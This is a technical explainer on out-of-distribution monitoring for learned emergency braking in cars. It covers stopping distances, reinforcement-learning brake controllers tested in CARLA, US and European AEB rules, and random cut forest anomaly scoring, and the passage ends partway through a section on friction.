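# Out-of-distribution monitoring of learned emergency braking in autonomous vehicles

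## How a learned emergency brake works and how it can fail

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes a car when a collision is imminent. Cameras, radar or lidar (a laser scanner) measure the road ahead, software works out how far away the nearest obstacle is and how fast the gap is closing, and the system applies the brakes if the driver has not braked in time. In a learned emergency brake, neural networks do some or all of the software's work. Such a network tends to work well on inputs that resemble its training examples, but it can be badly wrong on others, often with no sign of this in its output. Out-of-distribution monitoring separately checks whether the inputs still resemble the training data, so that the car can respond differently when they do not.

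Nearly all new cars sold in the US now have ordinary AEB. *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), an article from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports that 20 manufacturers have kept a 2016 pledge to fit it to at least 95% of the cars, SUVs, pickups and vans up to 10,000 pounds that they sell in the US. To qualify, a system only has to cut the car's speed by 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. Many current systems do far better, and a federal rule now due in 2029 will require more.

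### Time and distance

Time to collision is the time left before impact if nothing changes. At constant speed it is the gap divided by the closing speed, so a car doing 97 km/h (26.9 m/s) at 97.6 m from a stopped car has 3.6 seconds. If the car is already slowing down, the calculation has to include the deceleration. When the car is braking hard enough to stop short, time to collision has no finite value, so some software uses the inverse, which is zero when the car will stop in time and rises as the time to collision gets shorter.

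A car that slows steadily from speed v at deceleration a stops in v/a seconds. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so its stopping distance is v²/(2a), and doubling the speed quadruples the distance. Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, measured full braking of about 12.5 m/s² in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. At that rate a car needs 29 m to stop from 26.9 m/s. This is generous, since the deceleration exceeds the acceleration of gravity. At 8 m/s², closer to what an ordinary car manages on dry asphalt, the same stop takes 45 m. Any delay before the brakes take effect adds another 27 m for each second.

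Braking as hard as possible as soon as an obstacle appears risks a rear-end collision. *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control* (2019) points out that the car behind may not be able to stop as quickly. Its controller waits until the obstacle is close enough for the distance estimate to be reliable, then applies a deceleration of v²/(2d), which would stop a car moving at speed v in exactly the remaining distance d.

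A conventional AEB system is a set of hand-written rules. The one in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) selects no braking, light braking or full braking based on the time to collision and a warning index, which accounts for the braking distance and a two-second driver reaction time. These rules still depend on perception, so the system does not brake if the object detector misses the obstacle.

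### Two designs

A learned emergency brake can combine a perception network, which estimates the distance to the nearest obstacle from each camera image, with a controller that turns that distance and the car's speed into a brake command. The test system in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) works this way. In *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, Yuhas and Easwaran (2023) use a simpler variant that triggers an emergency stop whenever an object detector finds an object. They count two kinds of failure. In missed braking, the car brakes too late or not at all when a collision is imminent. In false braking, also called phantom or ghost braking, it brakes hard when nothing requires it.

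The alternative is a single network that maps the image directly to a brake value, usually along with steering and throttle. In *CARLA*, the paper that introduced the simulator of that name, Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) trained two such networks, one to imitate about 14 hours of human driving and the other from rewards alone, over the equivalent of 12 days of driving.

In the split design, an engineer can monitor the system by logging the distance estimate and comparing it with a radar reading, or with the true distance in a simulator. A single network produces no intermediate distance estimate, so the natural thing to check is the image itself.

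### Learning to brake by trial and error

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At every time step, the learner observes a state, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts its choices to maximize the total reward. For braking, the state can be just two numbers, distance and speed, and the action is a single number for how hard to press the brake.

The reward is where the designer says what a good stop is. Tran, Cai and colleagues, who belong to the same Vanderbilt University group as Cai and Koutsoukos, give theirs in full for a closely related controller. It is zero for as long as the car is still braking, and a penalty can arrive only at the end:

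- after a collision, −0.01 × I, where I is the impulse of the impact;
- after a stop more than 5 m from the obstacle, −[1.6 × (d − 5) + 20], where d is the distance left over.

A car that stops 15 m short of the obstacle therefore scores −36, and one that stops 6 m short scores −21.6. Stopping within 5 m without touching the obstacle scores 0, the best possible result. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.99, so at the start of a 128-step stop, the final penalty counts for about 28% of its full value. The formula doesn't include comfort, and the state has no measure of how reliable its distance value is.

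Both teams trained their controllers with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues designed for actions that vary continuously (*Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, 2015). (*Autonomous Braking and Throttle System* (2020) describes an earlier learned brake by Chae that had only four fixed brake levels to choose from.) DDPG trains two networks. The actor, μ, maps a state to an action. The critic, Q(s, a), estimates the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following the actor afterwards. Training stores each simulated step as a record of state, action, reward r and next state s′. It draws random batches of these records and moves the critic's estimate toward r + γQ(s′, μ(s′)), where γ is the discount factor, 0.99 here. It then adjusts the actor's weights to raise the critic's estimate. Slowly updated copies of both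 networks supply the target value, because a critic trained against its own latest output tends to diverge. Random noise on the actions ensures that the car also tries braking harder and softer than the actor would. After training, the car needs only the actor. The actor from Tran and colleagues has just two inputs, hidden layers of 50 and 30 units, and one output.

As far as is publicly known, AEB systems with reinforcement-learning controllers are still research, and no carmaker sells one. *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases* (2025) presents a DDPG controller that accounts for the cars both ahead and behind, and finds it safer in simulation than current driver-assistance algorithms during emergency braking in dense traffic. DDPG itself is also still being developed. *Enhancing Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients on Continuous Control Tasks* (2025),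 for example, changes how the algorithm uses its memory of past steps. Learned perception is much more likely to be on the road already. Neural networks are the usual tool for finding pedestrians in camera images, and IIHS reports that today's systems can typically detect pedestrians. However, IIHS rates cars on performance, and its article gives no figure for how many of them rely on a neural network.

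### The test bench

Cai and Koutsoukos ran their experiments in CARLA, a simulator built on a commercial game engine. A driving program connects to the simulator, receives camera images and measurements, and sends back steering, throttle and brake commands. It can also reset the scene and change the weather. This lets researchers test emergency braking without staging hundreds of motorway crashes with real cars. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes CARLA as a standard platform for driving research. The simulator has changed since 2020, however. Cai and Koutsoukos used version 0.9.5, while version 0.9.16, which @MattRoweEAIF announced in *CARLA 0.9.16 Release* (2025), includes a generative model that can change the weather and lighting in the simulator's output from a text prompt.

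In the simulation, a car approaches a stopped car at a random speed between 90 and 100 km/h and begins braking about 100 m away, roughly the range of the simulated camera. The camera delivers 20 images a second, so the car covers about 1.3 m between images. The controller trained for 1,000 practice runs, with a reward designed to make it stop 1 to 3 m behind the other car.

Cai and Koutsoukos trained the perception network on 8,160 images. For these images, they set CARLA's rain level, which runs from 0 to 100, at random between 0 and 20. On test images from the same range, the distance estimate was off by 0.56 m on average. They took this error into account when they chose 1 m as the closest acceptable stop.

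The system works when conditions match the training data. In one published run, the car starts 97.56 m from the lead car at 96.84 km/h and stops 7.00 seconds later, 1.98 m behind it. Its average deceleration is 3.8 m/s², less than a third of the simulated brakes' maximum. The controller has learned a gentle stop that uses nearly the whole gap, which leaves little room for error in the distance estimate near the end.

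To produce failures, Cai and Koutsoukos increased the rain during the approach. Each run began with a rain level between 0 and 10. After 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, the level started to rise at a random rate, and it leveled off around the five-second mark. The rain level stayed below 20 in 108 of the 200 runs and went above 20 in the other 92.

### The crash

In the published failure, the rain level rises above 20 at 2.0 seconds, and the error in the distance estimate starts to grow, reaching almost 11 m. The controller keeps computing brake commands from the wrong distance, and the car hits the lead car.

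The outcome suggests that the distance estimate was too long. With an estimate 11 m too long, a controller that aims to stop 2 m short of the lead car is actually aiming for a point 9 m past its bumper. The margin would cover an error of half a metre, but this error is several times larger than the margin. Better control would not have helped. Tran and colleagues had proved their related controller safe for four seconds of braking from about 97 m and 25 m/s, but their proof assumes the distance is exact.

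CARLA's *Python API reference* states that weather settings affect the colour camera but not vehicle physics or the other sensors, and Cai and Koutsoukos say the same of their simulated rain. The simulated road therefore has as much grip in a downpour as in sunshine. On a real wet road, the deceleration a in the stopping distance v²/(2a) would fall too. At 5 m/s², stopping from 26.9 m/s takes 72 m instead of 29 m. The run demonstrates a perception failure in isolation, but it is a poor guide to how a car behaves in heavy rain, where the brakes would also respond differently than they did in the controller's training.

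Images with rain between 0 and 20 are in-distribution for this perception network, meaning that they resemble its training data. Images with heavier rain are out-of-distribution (OOD). The boundary comes from how Cai and Koutsoukos collected their data. An image at 21 looks much like an image at 19, so there is no reason to expect the network to start failing exactly at 20.

Whether an input is out-of-distribution also depends on which component receives it. A rainy image can be out-of-distribution for the perception network, while the wrong distance the network outputs is in-distribution for the braking controller. For example, an estimate of 40 m at 60 km/h was common in the controller's training, whatever the true distance is now. Checking the controller's inputs one at a time would probably miss this failure.

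A network can still respond correctly to an out-of-distribution input. Cai and Koutsoukos also tested the single-network driver that comes with CARLA, on a corner with black lines painted across the road to mislead it. The training images contained no such lines, yet only 69 of 105 runs ended in a crash. Images that look almost normal can also cause failures. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder for Regression*, Cai, Li and Koutsoukos (2020) made tiny changes to each camera image, calculated to push the distance estimate toward 100 m however close the lead car was. This also caused a collision, although they grant that such an attack may not be physically possible.

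A monitor is a separate component that checks a learned component's inputs and raises an alarm when they are out-of-distribution. A monitor would have time to help here. If the crash run began like the successful one, the car still had about 50 m to go when the rain passed 20. The monitors in this experiment took less than a second on average to raise an alarm. After a full second, the car would have had 34 m left and needed only about 10 m to stop under full braking on the simulator's dry-grip road.

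Whether an image is out-of-distribution depends on the training data, but the car has to cope with its whole operational design domain, which is the range of roads, speeds, weather and traffic the system is designed for. The designer chooses this domain, and the training data may not cover all of it. If a manufacturer approved this brake for motorways in any rain, for example, every image with rain above 20 would be inside the operational design domain but out-of-distribution, and the car would still have to handle it safely.

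## Setting the requirements for the monitor

A monitor is meant to prevent missed braking, but it can cause false braking if the car brakes hard in response to a mistaken alarm. A quicker or more sensitive monitor usually raises more mistaken alarms. The designer therefore has to decide how late an alarm may come and how often it may be wrong before choosing a detection method.

### The two hazards

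In missed braking, the car hits whatever is in front of it, and short delays have large effects. Take a car at 95 km/h that can brake at 8 m/s². If it starts braking a tenth of a second after the last moment at which it could still have stopped, it hits the obstacle at 23 km/h. If it starts half a second late, it hits at 52 km/h. (A late start uses up x metres of road, and the speed left at impact is √(2ax).)

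Even slow impacts injure pedestrians. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) responded to carmakers who wanted its new braking rule to allow contact at low speed. It estimated that a pedestrian struck at up to 5 mph has a 75% chance of a minor injury and a 1% chance of a serious injury or worse. For a rear-end crash between cars whose speeds differ by 10 mph, NHTSA estimated these chances at 21.9% and roughly 1%, though it warns that its data on slow rear-end crashes are imprecise.

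False braking does harm mainly by causing rear-end collisions, and how long the car brakes matters at least as much as how hard. If the car brakes at 8 m/s² and the driver behind has not yet reacted, the gap between them shrinks by 4t² metres in t seconds. It shrinks by 1 m in half a second and by 16 m in two seconds, by which time the speeds differ by 58 km/h.

Drivers can do little about either hazard. AEB activates when the driver has not braked enough, so if it fails to brake, the only backup is often someone who wasn't looking. The collision warning may also fail if it depends on the same perception network. During false braking, the driver may be alert, but the event can end within a second or two, and the person who most needs to react is the driver behind. A driverless car has no human backup for either hazard.

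The hazards also differ in how often they can arise. ISO 26262, the car industry's functional-safety standard, calls this exposure and grades it alongside severity and controllability. False braking can happen at any moment on any road, while missed braking requires an imminent collision, which most drives never include. False braking is also a danger the system creates, whereas a car that misses an emergency is in about as much danger as it would have been without AEB, unless the driver had come to rely on it.

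### Evidence from the road

Hyundai's recall of May 2026 is a recent example of false braking. NHTSA (2026) lists 421,078 Santa Cruz pickups and Tucson SUVs from model years 2025 and 2026 whose front-camera software could apply the brakes too early. Hyundai's defect report to NHTSA attributes this to "conservatively tuned" camera logic, so the system was working as designed. According to Consumer Reports (2026), the company had received 376 reports by late April, including four crashes in which another vehicle hit a Hyundai from behind, and four injuries. The remedy is a software update. An Australian recall notice, *Hyundai Motor Company*, covers another 36,496 Tucsons and describes a slightly different fault, in which the car may keep braking after it no longer needs to.

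Other cases are less settled. In January 2025, NHTSA moved an investigation of Honda cars to an engineering analysis, the last step before a possible recall. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025), which opened the analysis, lists 106 complaints. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *NHTSA expands investigation into Honda vehicles over inadvertent automatic emergency braking systems* puts the number of vehicles at 295,125, and Accardi's *Key Honda Safety System Under Investigation For Causing Crashes* adds that Honda acknowledged 412 reports. NHTSA's similar analysis of Daimler heavy trucks counts 347 incidents, 24 of them with a crash or fire. None of these documents traces the braking to out-of-distribution inputs, but they are evidence of what false braking does and how much of it regulators tolerate.

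The Hyundai numbers, one report for every 1,120 cars, allow a rough estimate of that tolerance. If each car had been on the road for 300 hours, which is a guess, that is one report per 336,000 hours of driving. Most drivers who experience a false stop probably never report it, so the true rate may have been a hundred times higher, or one event in about 3,400 hours. To match even that rate, a monitor that checks 20 images a second could cause hard braking by mistake only once in about 240 million images. The 200 simulated approaches in Cai and Koutsoukos's rain experiment, at about seven seconds each, add up to only 23 minutes. An experiment of that size can show that a monitor works, but it provides almost no evidence of whether drivers would tolerate it.

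Missed braking is harder to find in complaints, because a driver who crashes may not know that the car should have braked, so track tests are better evidence. NHTSA's press release *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* (November 24, 2026) reports that model year 2025 cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, said in a petition, as summarized by NHTSA, that no car in the agency's earlier tests avoided the pedestrian dummy every time at 65 km/h in the dark.

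Unusual clothing can also cause misses. In early 2025 IIHS published night tests of three cars with a dummy that wore, among other outfits, reflective strips like those road workers wear to be seen. Two of the cars mostly failed to stop for the dummy when it wore the strips, while the third hardly ever hit the dummy. People in reflective strips may have been rare in the first two cars' training data, which would make this an out-of-distribution failure, but this is a guess without access to that data.

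### What the US standard requires

The US rule is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127. Its text, in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the government's online code of regulations, requires AEB to work between 10 and 145 km/h when the obstacle is a vehicle, and between 10 and 73 km/h when it is a pedestrian. On the test track, the car must not touch the target at all:

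| Target | Speed of the test car (km/h) | Light |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stopped car | 10–80, or 70–100 if the driver also brakes | Day |
| Car moving at 20 km/h | 40–80, or 70–100 if the driver also brakes | Day |
| Car 12–40 m ahead that starts to brake | 50 or 80 | Day |
| Adult crossing from the right | 10–60 | Day and night |
| Adult crossing from the left | 10–60 | Day |
| Child stepping out from behind parked cars | 10–50 | Day |
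| Adult standing in the road | 10–55 | Day and night |
| Adult walking along the road | 10–65 | Day and night |

Night here means very dark conditions, with at most 0.2 lux of light apart from the car's own headlamps. Carmakers asked for several attempts per test, such as requiring five passes out of seven, but NHTSA refused.

Two further tests check for false braking. The car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate of the kind used to cover roadworks, and then between two parked cars 4.5 m apart. AEB must not add 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more to whatever braking the driver applies in either test. NHTSA chose these situations because they are common and engineers already know they are difficult. It acknowledges that they are far from comprehensive and relies on recalls to deal with other cases of false braking.

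All these tests exclude many of the conditions that an out-of-distribution monitor is meant to detect. The eCFR specifies a dry, even track with good grip, clean sensors, and no rain, fog or smoke. Testers may not drive toward or away from a low sun or pass under a bridge, and the lane markings have to be straight. These conditions are sensible for a repeatable test, but a braking system could pass every test and still fail in the heavy rain that caused the simulated crash.

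The standard's section on malfunctions comes closest to requiring a monitor. The system must continuously check for malfunctions, including any loss of performance "caused solely by sensor obstructions", and must light a warning lamp when it finds one. An unfamiliar image probably does not count as a malfunction. When carmakers complained that the requirement had no limits, NHTSA replied that they need not detect every condition that could reduce performance. It said that what counts as a malfunction depends on the design, and that the manufacturer is best placed to decide. It added that a typical compliance test creates an obvious fault, for example by cutting the power to the system.

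The requirement clearly covers a camera blocked by mud, but it may not cover a clean camera that sends the network an image unlike its training data. The lamp must also come on whenever the system lowers its own performance below the required level, so it would have to alert the driver if a monitor switched AEB off or weakened it after an alarm. The standard allows the system to reduce its functions in this way, although the driver gets no general off switch for AEB. Toyota argued that such reductions are necessary because a misaligned sensor could otherwise keep causing false braking.

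### The proposed delay

The current rule requires large manufacturers to comply by September 1, 2029. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving that date to September 1, 2031, with a deadline one year later for small manufacturers. The change is still a proposal, open for comment for 60 days after publication, although the press release's title says the department "extends" the mandate. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (2026), an article from the law firm Nelson Mullins, notes that the 2029 date applies until a change is final, and that a court challenge to the rule is on hold.

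NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". The agency cites weak results at high speed and in low light, and proposes a procedure for checking that AEB can detect a malfunction and alert the driver. Its request for data on false braking and the risks of unexpected braking is the most interesting part for designing a monitor. Two years earlier, carmakers had argued that the no-contact tests would force them to build brakes that react too readily. NHTSA called this speculative, said that nobody had data on it, and assumed in its cost-benefit analysis that the rate of false braking would stay the same. If manufacturers now supply the data, designers will have better evidence than complaint counts.

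Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary. The group, an alliance of safety organizations and insurers, points out that the industry already had more than five years, that 90% of new cars have some form of AEB, and that the department delaying the rule is speeding up the approval of autonomous vehicles, which also depend on automatic braking. The 90% figure is weak support, since a car could meet the industry's 2016 pledge with a system that falls far short of the new tests. The point about autonomous vehicles is stronger, because if today's systems can't reliably stop for a pedestrian in the dark with a driver on board, it is odd to speed up the approval of cars without one.

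### Europe's tests

UN Regulation 152, which applies to cars and vans in the EU, Japan and other countries, is less strict than the US standard, FMVSS No. 127. It covers braking for other vehicles between 10 and 60 km/h, and toward the top of that range it accepts a collision at reduced speed, where the US standard allows none. Its pedestrian requirement applies in daylight. Its warning requirement, like the US one, concerns system faults.

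Euro NCAP is a consumer rating, so a car can do badly in it and still be sold. It goes further than UN Regulation 152, with pedestrian tests at night and tests with cyclists and motorcyclists. NHTSA describes its own 10 km/h lower limit and its following distances as consistent with Euro NCAP's. The wider set of targets gives manufacturers a reason to train on more kinds of input. But the score depends on whether the car avoids the target and doesn't measure whether it can recognize an unfamiliar input.

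None of the three clearly requires out-of-distribution detection, so a manufacturer that wants a monitor has to write its own requirements, starting with a list of the changes the monitor should detect.

### Which changes should the monitor catch?

The usual classification comes from statistics. Write x for a component's input and y for the correct output, for example a camera image and the true distance. Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos (2022), in *Variational Autoencoder for Classification and Regression for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, separate four kinds of shift by what changes and what stays the same:

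- covariate shift: the inputs P(x) change, but the correct output for each input, P(y|x), does not;
- label shift: the correct outputs P(y) change, but what each one looks like, P(x|y), does not;
- concept shift: P(y|x) changes while P(x) stays the same;
- label concept shift: P(x|y) changes while P(y) stays the same.

For an emergency brake, it is more practical to start from what happens on the road.

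**Changed appearance.** Rain, darkness and glare change the image without changing the distance to the car ahead. This is covariate shift, which the simulated rain produced. It is often harmless. For example, rain only just above level 20 is probably harmless for that perception network.

The braking controller described earlier trained on approaches that began at 90 to 100 km/h. If an approach begins at 130 km/h, the controller is extrapolating and has much less room for error. A yes-or-no check of the starting speed would treat an approach that begins at 85 km/h the same way, even though the controller often passed through 85 km/h while slowing down in training. A change in how often familiar values occur, such as more short distances in city traffic, is label shift. Each input still looks normal on its own, and the brake may handle all of them well.

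**New objects.** A perception network that learned distance from ordinary cars may misjudge a vehicle of unusual size or shape. Cai and colleagues class this as label concept shift, because a vehicle at 40 m no longer looks like the vehicles at 40 m in the training data. The harm depends on the direction of the error. If the network mistakes a small, nearby vehicle for a normal one further away, the car brakes late. If it judges a vehicle to be closer than it is, the car brakes early, which can lead to false braking.

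A wet road, worn brakes or a heavy load can change the car's dynamics so that the same brake command slows it less. Distance and speed may each stay within their usual ranges, so a monitor can detect the change only by comparing successive readings with the commands between them. Better grip than in training also changes the dynamics, but the same command then slows the car more than it would have in training, and the likely result is a stop that is too abrupt or too far from the obstacle.

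Concept shift is a change in the relation between the input and the correct output. Suppose a workshop replaces the camera with one that has a longer lens. A car 60 m away now fills as much of the image as a car 40 m away used to. The images look normal, but the distances that the network estimates from them are wrong. To the extent that the images are the same as before, this is concept shift, and no monitor that uses only the images can detect it. Any score such a monitor computes is a function of the image x, so if P(x) is unchanged, the scores have the same distribution as before and the monitor raises alarms no more often than on normal data.

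Cai and colleagues give their monitor the network's output as well as its input, to cover more kinds of shift. This does not help when the shift leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged, because the network computes its output from the input. An independent measurement, such as distance measured by radar, would help. If the car's dynamics change, its actual deceleration can serve as the independent measurement.

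Developers should therefore specify which of these changes the monitor covers and which are left to radar, a range check or another part of the car. They should also treat harmless shifts separately. A monitor that flags rain at level 21 is correct by the statistical definition, but if the brake still works, the alarm has no benefit, and a hard stop in response would be false braking. For each test case, developers need to record whether the input was out-of-distribution and, separately, whether the brake still met its requirements. An alarm on a harmless shift may be acceptable if the car reacts gently, but a missed alarm on a harmful shift may not be acceptable at all.

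### How much time is there?

With an obstacle at distance D and a car at speed v that can brake at a, braking has to start within

t = D/v − v/(2a).

The first term is the time to collision at constant speed, and the second is the time the car would take to cover its stopping distance at that speed. A car travelling at 95 km/h (26.4 m/s) and braking at 8 m/s² needs 44 m to stop. If the obstacle comes into view at 100 m, braking must begin within 2.1 seconds.

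The monitor can't use all of that time, because the computer has to process the image, the brakes take a moment to build up pressure, and the car should stop a little short of the obstacle. The last column of the table below subtracts 0.4 seconds for processing and brake pressure, and the time the car takes to cover a final 2 m. Both allowances are assumptions, and a real project would replace them with measurements from its own car. "Wet" means braking at 5 m/s².

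| Situation | Stopping distance | Braking must start within | Longest detection delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stopped car at 100 m, 95 km/h, dry | 44 m | 2.1 s | 1.7 s |
| The same, wet | 70 m | 1.2 s | 0.7 s |
| Pedestrian at 40 m, 50 km/h, dry | 12 m | 2.0 s | 1.5 s |
| The same, wet | 19 m | 1.5 s | 0.9 s |
| Pedestrian at 40 m, 60 km/h, dry | 17 m | 1.4 s | 0.8 s |
| The same, wet | 28 m | 0.7 s | 0.2 s |

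The pedestrian in town is no easier for the monitor than the stopped car on the motorway. The pedestrian is much closer, but the autonomous vehicle is slower and stops in a quarter of the distance it needs on the motorway. Driving 10 km/h faster in town eliminates almost half of the monitor's time on a dry road and most of it on a wet one.

If the operational design domain includes all six situations, the shortest delay sets the requirement at 0.2 seconds, or four images at 20 a second. For the motorway alone, the requirement is 0.7 seconds, or about 13 images. The monitors in the rain experiment took less than a second on average, which fits the dry motorway but may not fit the wet one. A monitor that usually takes half a second but sometimes takes two will miss the deadline in the slow cases, so the requirement should state what share of harmful shifts the monitor has to catch in time,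 rather than an average delay.

These limits assume the worst case, in which the shift begins just as the obstacle comes into view. If heavy rain started ten minutes earlier, the monitor has had time to raise the alarm, and the car can already have slowed down. The tight limits matter for sudden changes, such as low sun at the end of a tunnel, and when the obstacle itself is unfamiliar.

They also assume that the car brakes fully after an alarm. Braking at a gentler 4 m/s² would be easier on the driver behind, but stopping from 95 km/h would take 87 m. Braking would have to start within half a second, which would leave the monitor practically no time after the same allowances. A designer who wants gentler braking because false alarms will happen needs an earlier alarm or sensors with a longer range.

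Some emergencies leave too little time for any monitor that needs several images to decide. According to NHTSA, the carmakers' simulation of one version of the US test with a child behind parked cars gives the whole system 0.35 seconds to respond. Setting aside 0.4 seconds for processing and brake pressure leaves no time for the monitor. In that case, either the perception network has to be right without the monitor's help, or the car needs a second sensor covering the same scene.

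## Monitoring the sensor readings of a reinforcement-learning controller

A braking controller trained by reinforcement learning reads only a few numbers at each time step, so its monitor can be much simpler than one for camera images. The simplest is a range check, which raises an alarm when, for example, the speed exceeds the highest speed in the training data. However, range checks miss unusual combinations of normal readings. A speed of 20 m/s and a distance of 10 m from an obstacle are each normal, but together they mean the car is about to crash. A better monitor uses all the readings together to compute a nonconformity score, which measures how much an input differs from the training data.

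### Scoring a reading with random cuts

Guha, Mishra and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Random Cut Forest Based Anomaly Detection On Streams*, introduced a method that scores a reading by how easily random cuts separate it from the rest of the data. It builds a tree in four steps:

1. For each input, such as distance or speed, find the range: the largest value minus the smallest.
2. Pick one input at random, with a probability proportional to its range.
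3. Pick a random cut between the smallest and largest values of that input, and split the points into two groups.
4. Repeat this in each group until every point is alone.

A point's depth in the tree is the number of cuts needed to isolate it. A forest is a collection of such trees, each with its own random cuts.

To score a new reading, the algorithm inserts it into each tree and adds up how much deeper the other points become. Guha and colleagues call this sum the displacement and prove that its expected value is the expected number of points on the other side of the cut that isolates the reading. If the first cut isolates the reading, every other point moves down one level. A reading far from all the others tends to be isolated near the top of the tree and so to have a large displacement.

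Take four training readings from the end of an approach, each with a distance in metres and a speed in m/s: (10, 6), (14, 8), (18, 9) and (20, 10). The new reading is (20, 30), a car that is much too fast for its distance. With this reading included, distance has a range of 10 and speed a range of 24, so the first cut falls on speed with a probability of 24/34. It falls between 10 and 30 m/s with a probability of 20/34, or 59%. In that case, the new reading is alone at once and its displacement is 4. Otherwise, the cut splits off one, two or three of the training readings, and the procedure continues with the rest. Over all possible trees, the expected displacement is

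(20/34) × 4 + (6/34) × 2.58 + (5/34) × 1.87 + (3/34) × 1 = 3.17.

The last three terms cover the cases in which one, two or three training readings split off before the reading being tested. An ordinary reading of (16, 9) has training readings on both sides, and these usually split off before it is alone, so its expected displacement is only 1.21.

The isolation forest, an older method, chooses which input to cut uniformly at random. Guha and colleagues show why this can fail, using an example with two clusters of 1,000 points and ten outliers halfway between them. Only one of the 30 inputs separates the outliers from the clusters. The other 29 contain slight noise, so the isolation forest makes most of its cuts on noisy inputs. In ten trials, between 48 and 430 ordinary points scored at least as high as the strangest outlier. The random cut forest usually placed all ten outliers among the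 top 20 scores.

The drawback is that the choice of units now affects the result. If the same example gives distance in centimetres, the distance range becomes 1,000, and the chance that the first cut isolates the new reading drops from 59% to 2%.

### The reduced forest

A braking controller can produce hundreds of thousands of training readings, most of them nearly identical, and large trees are slow to search. In *Reduced Robust Random Cut Forest for Out-Of-Distribution detection in machine learning models*, Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022) therefore keep only the readings that outline the data. They build a forest from a small random sample and compute its average score. Then they insert the remaining readings one at a time, keeping a reading if its score, averaged over the trees, is at least as high as the current average and deleting it otherwise. This removes most of the readings in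 crowded regions but keeps those in sparse regions.

The alarm threshold is the highest score among the readings that stay in the forest. On the road, the monitor inserts each new reading into the forest, computes its score, and raises an alarm if the score reaches the threshold. It then deletes the reading so that the forest stays the same.

Vardhan and Sztipanovits tested this on a simulated car that approaches a stationary obstacle from 100 m away, at a random speed between 40 and 70 mph (64 to 113 km/h). A DDPG controller, trained for 5,000 runs, takes the distance, speed and road friction coefficient as input. Its reward is highest when the car stops 5 to 10 m from the obstacle. Training produced 367,035 readings. The procedure started from a random 1,000 of these, whose average score was about 6.4, and kept 11,134 readings, or 3% of the total. The forest has 100 trees, and the resulting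 threshold was about 118.6.

The threshold is a maximum, so a single freak reading in the training data can set it. The published pseudocode also stores each reading's score on insertion, when the forest may hold as few as 1,000 points. If the first cut isolates a reading, that reading displaces every other point, so it could score eleven times as high in the finished forest. Rescoring all the kept readings once the forest is complete would make their scores comparable with those of readings taken on the road.

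A more serious problem is that the data used to define normal may include crashes. The total averages about 73 readings per training run, which suggests that the data cover the whole of training, including early runs in which the car still crashed. If readings from just before those crashes are rare, the reduction tends to keep them in the forest, because it favours sparse regions. A later reading close to one of them can then get a low score even though it is far from everything else, an effect that Guha and colleagues call outlier masking. kLabUM's *Measuring anomalies*, part of the documentation for the software library that Vardhan and Sztipanovits adapted, describes a more robust score that divides the displacement of a whole group of neighbouring points by the size of the group. For a brake, building the forest only from successful stops by the finished controller would be safer still.

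### Three test runs

Vardhan and Sztipanovits plot the score for three runs. In the first, which matches the training conditions, the score stays below the threshold throughout. In the second, the obstacle moves toward the car at 2 m/s, and the score starts below the threshold and rises above it only as the car gets close. In the third, the obstacle is stationary but the car starts at 75 mph, and the score hovers around the threshold at first and then climbs well above it. They report that the car crashes in both changed conditions.

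The alarm at 75 mph comes early enough that a fallback could have prevented the crash. Stopping 5 m short of the obstacle from that speed takes an average deceleration of 5.9 m/s², which an ordinary car can manage on a dry road. But a range check on speed would have raised the same alarm with a single comparison, and its output would not have hovered.

The moving obstacle is a better test of the forest because no reading is out of range at the start, and here the alarm comes late. The controller's inputs include the car's speed but not the obstacle's, and 90 m at 60 mph is a familiar combination whether or not the obstacle is moving. The readings become unusual only once the car is closer than it should be at its current speed, and by then most of the time for braking is gone. The plotted run is also an easy case, because its obstacle moves at 2 m/s, the top of the 0.1 to 2 m/s range for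 this condition.

The experiment has one plotted run per condition and no false-alarm rate, so it shows that the forest can react to these changes, but not how reliably. Even if 95% of normal runs caused a false alarm, one in twenty would still have none, like the one in the plot.

A low score doesn't guarantee a safe stop either. In *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022) tested a similar controller on starting speeds drawn from its training distribution. They needed an average of 10,738 random runs to find one failure, about twice the number of runs used to train the controller. The speeds followed a normal distribution with a mean of 38 mph and a standard deviation of 11 mph. About one draw in 10,738 exceeds 79 mph, so the failures may have been the fastest starts, which a forest might well flag. If they happened at ordinary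 speeds, a monitor that looks for unfamiliar readings would have missed them.

### Why the forest may overlook friction

Friction was constant in training, so the trees contain no cuts on it, and it keeps the same value in all three runs. Vardhan and Sztipanovits don't mention rescaling the inputs. If they used the raw values, distance has a range of 100 m and speed a range of 31 m/s.

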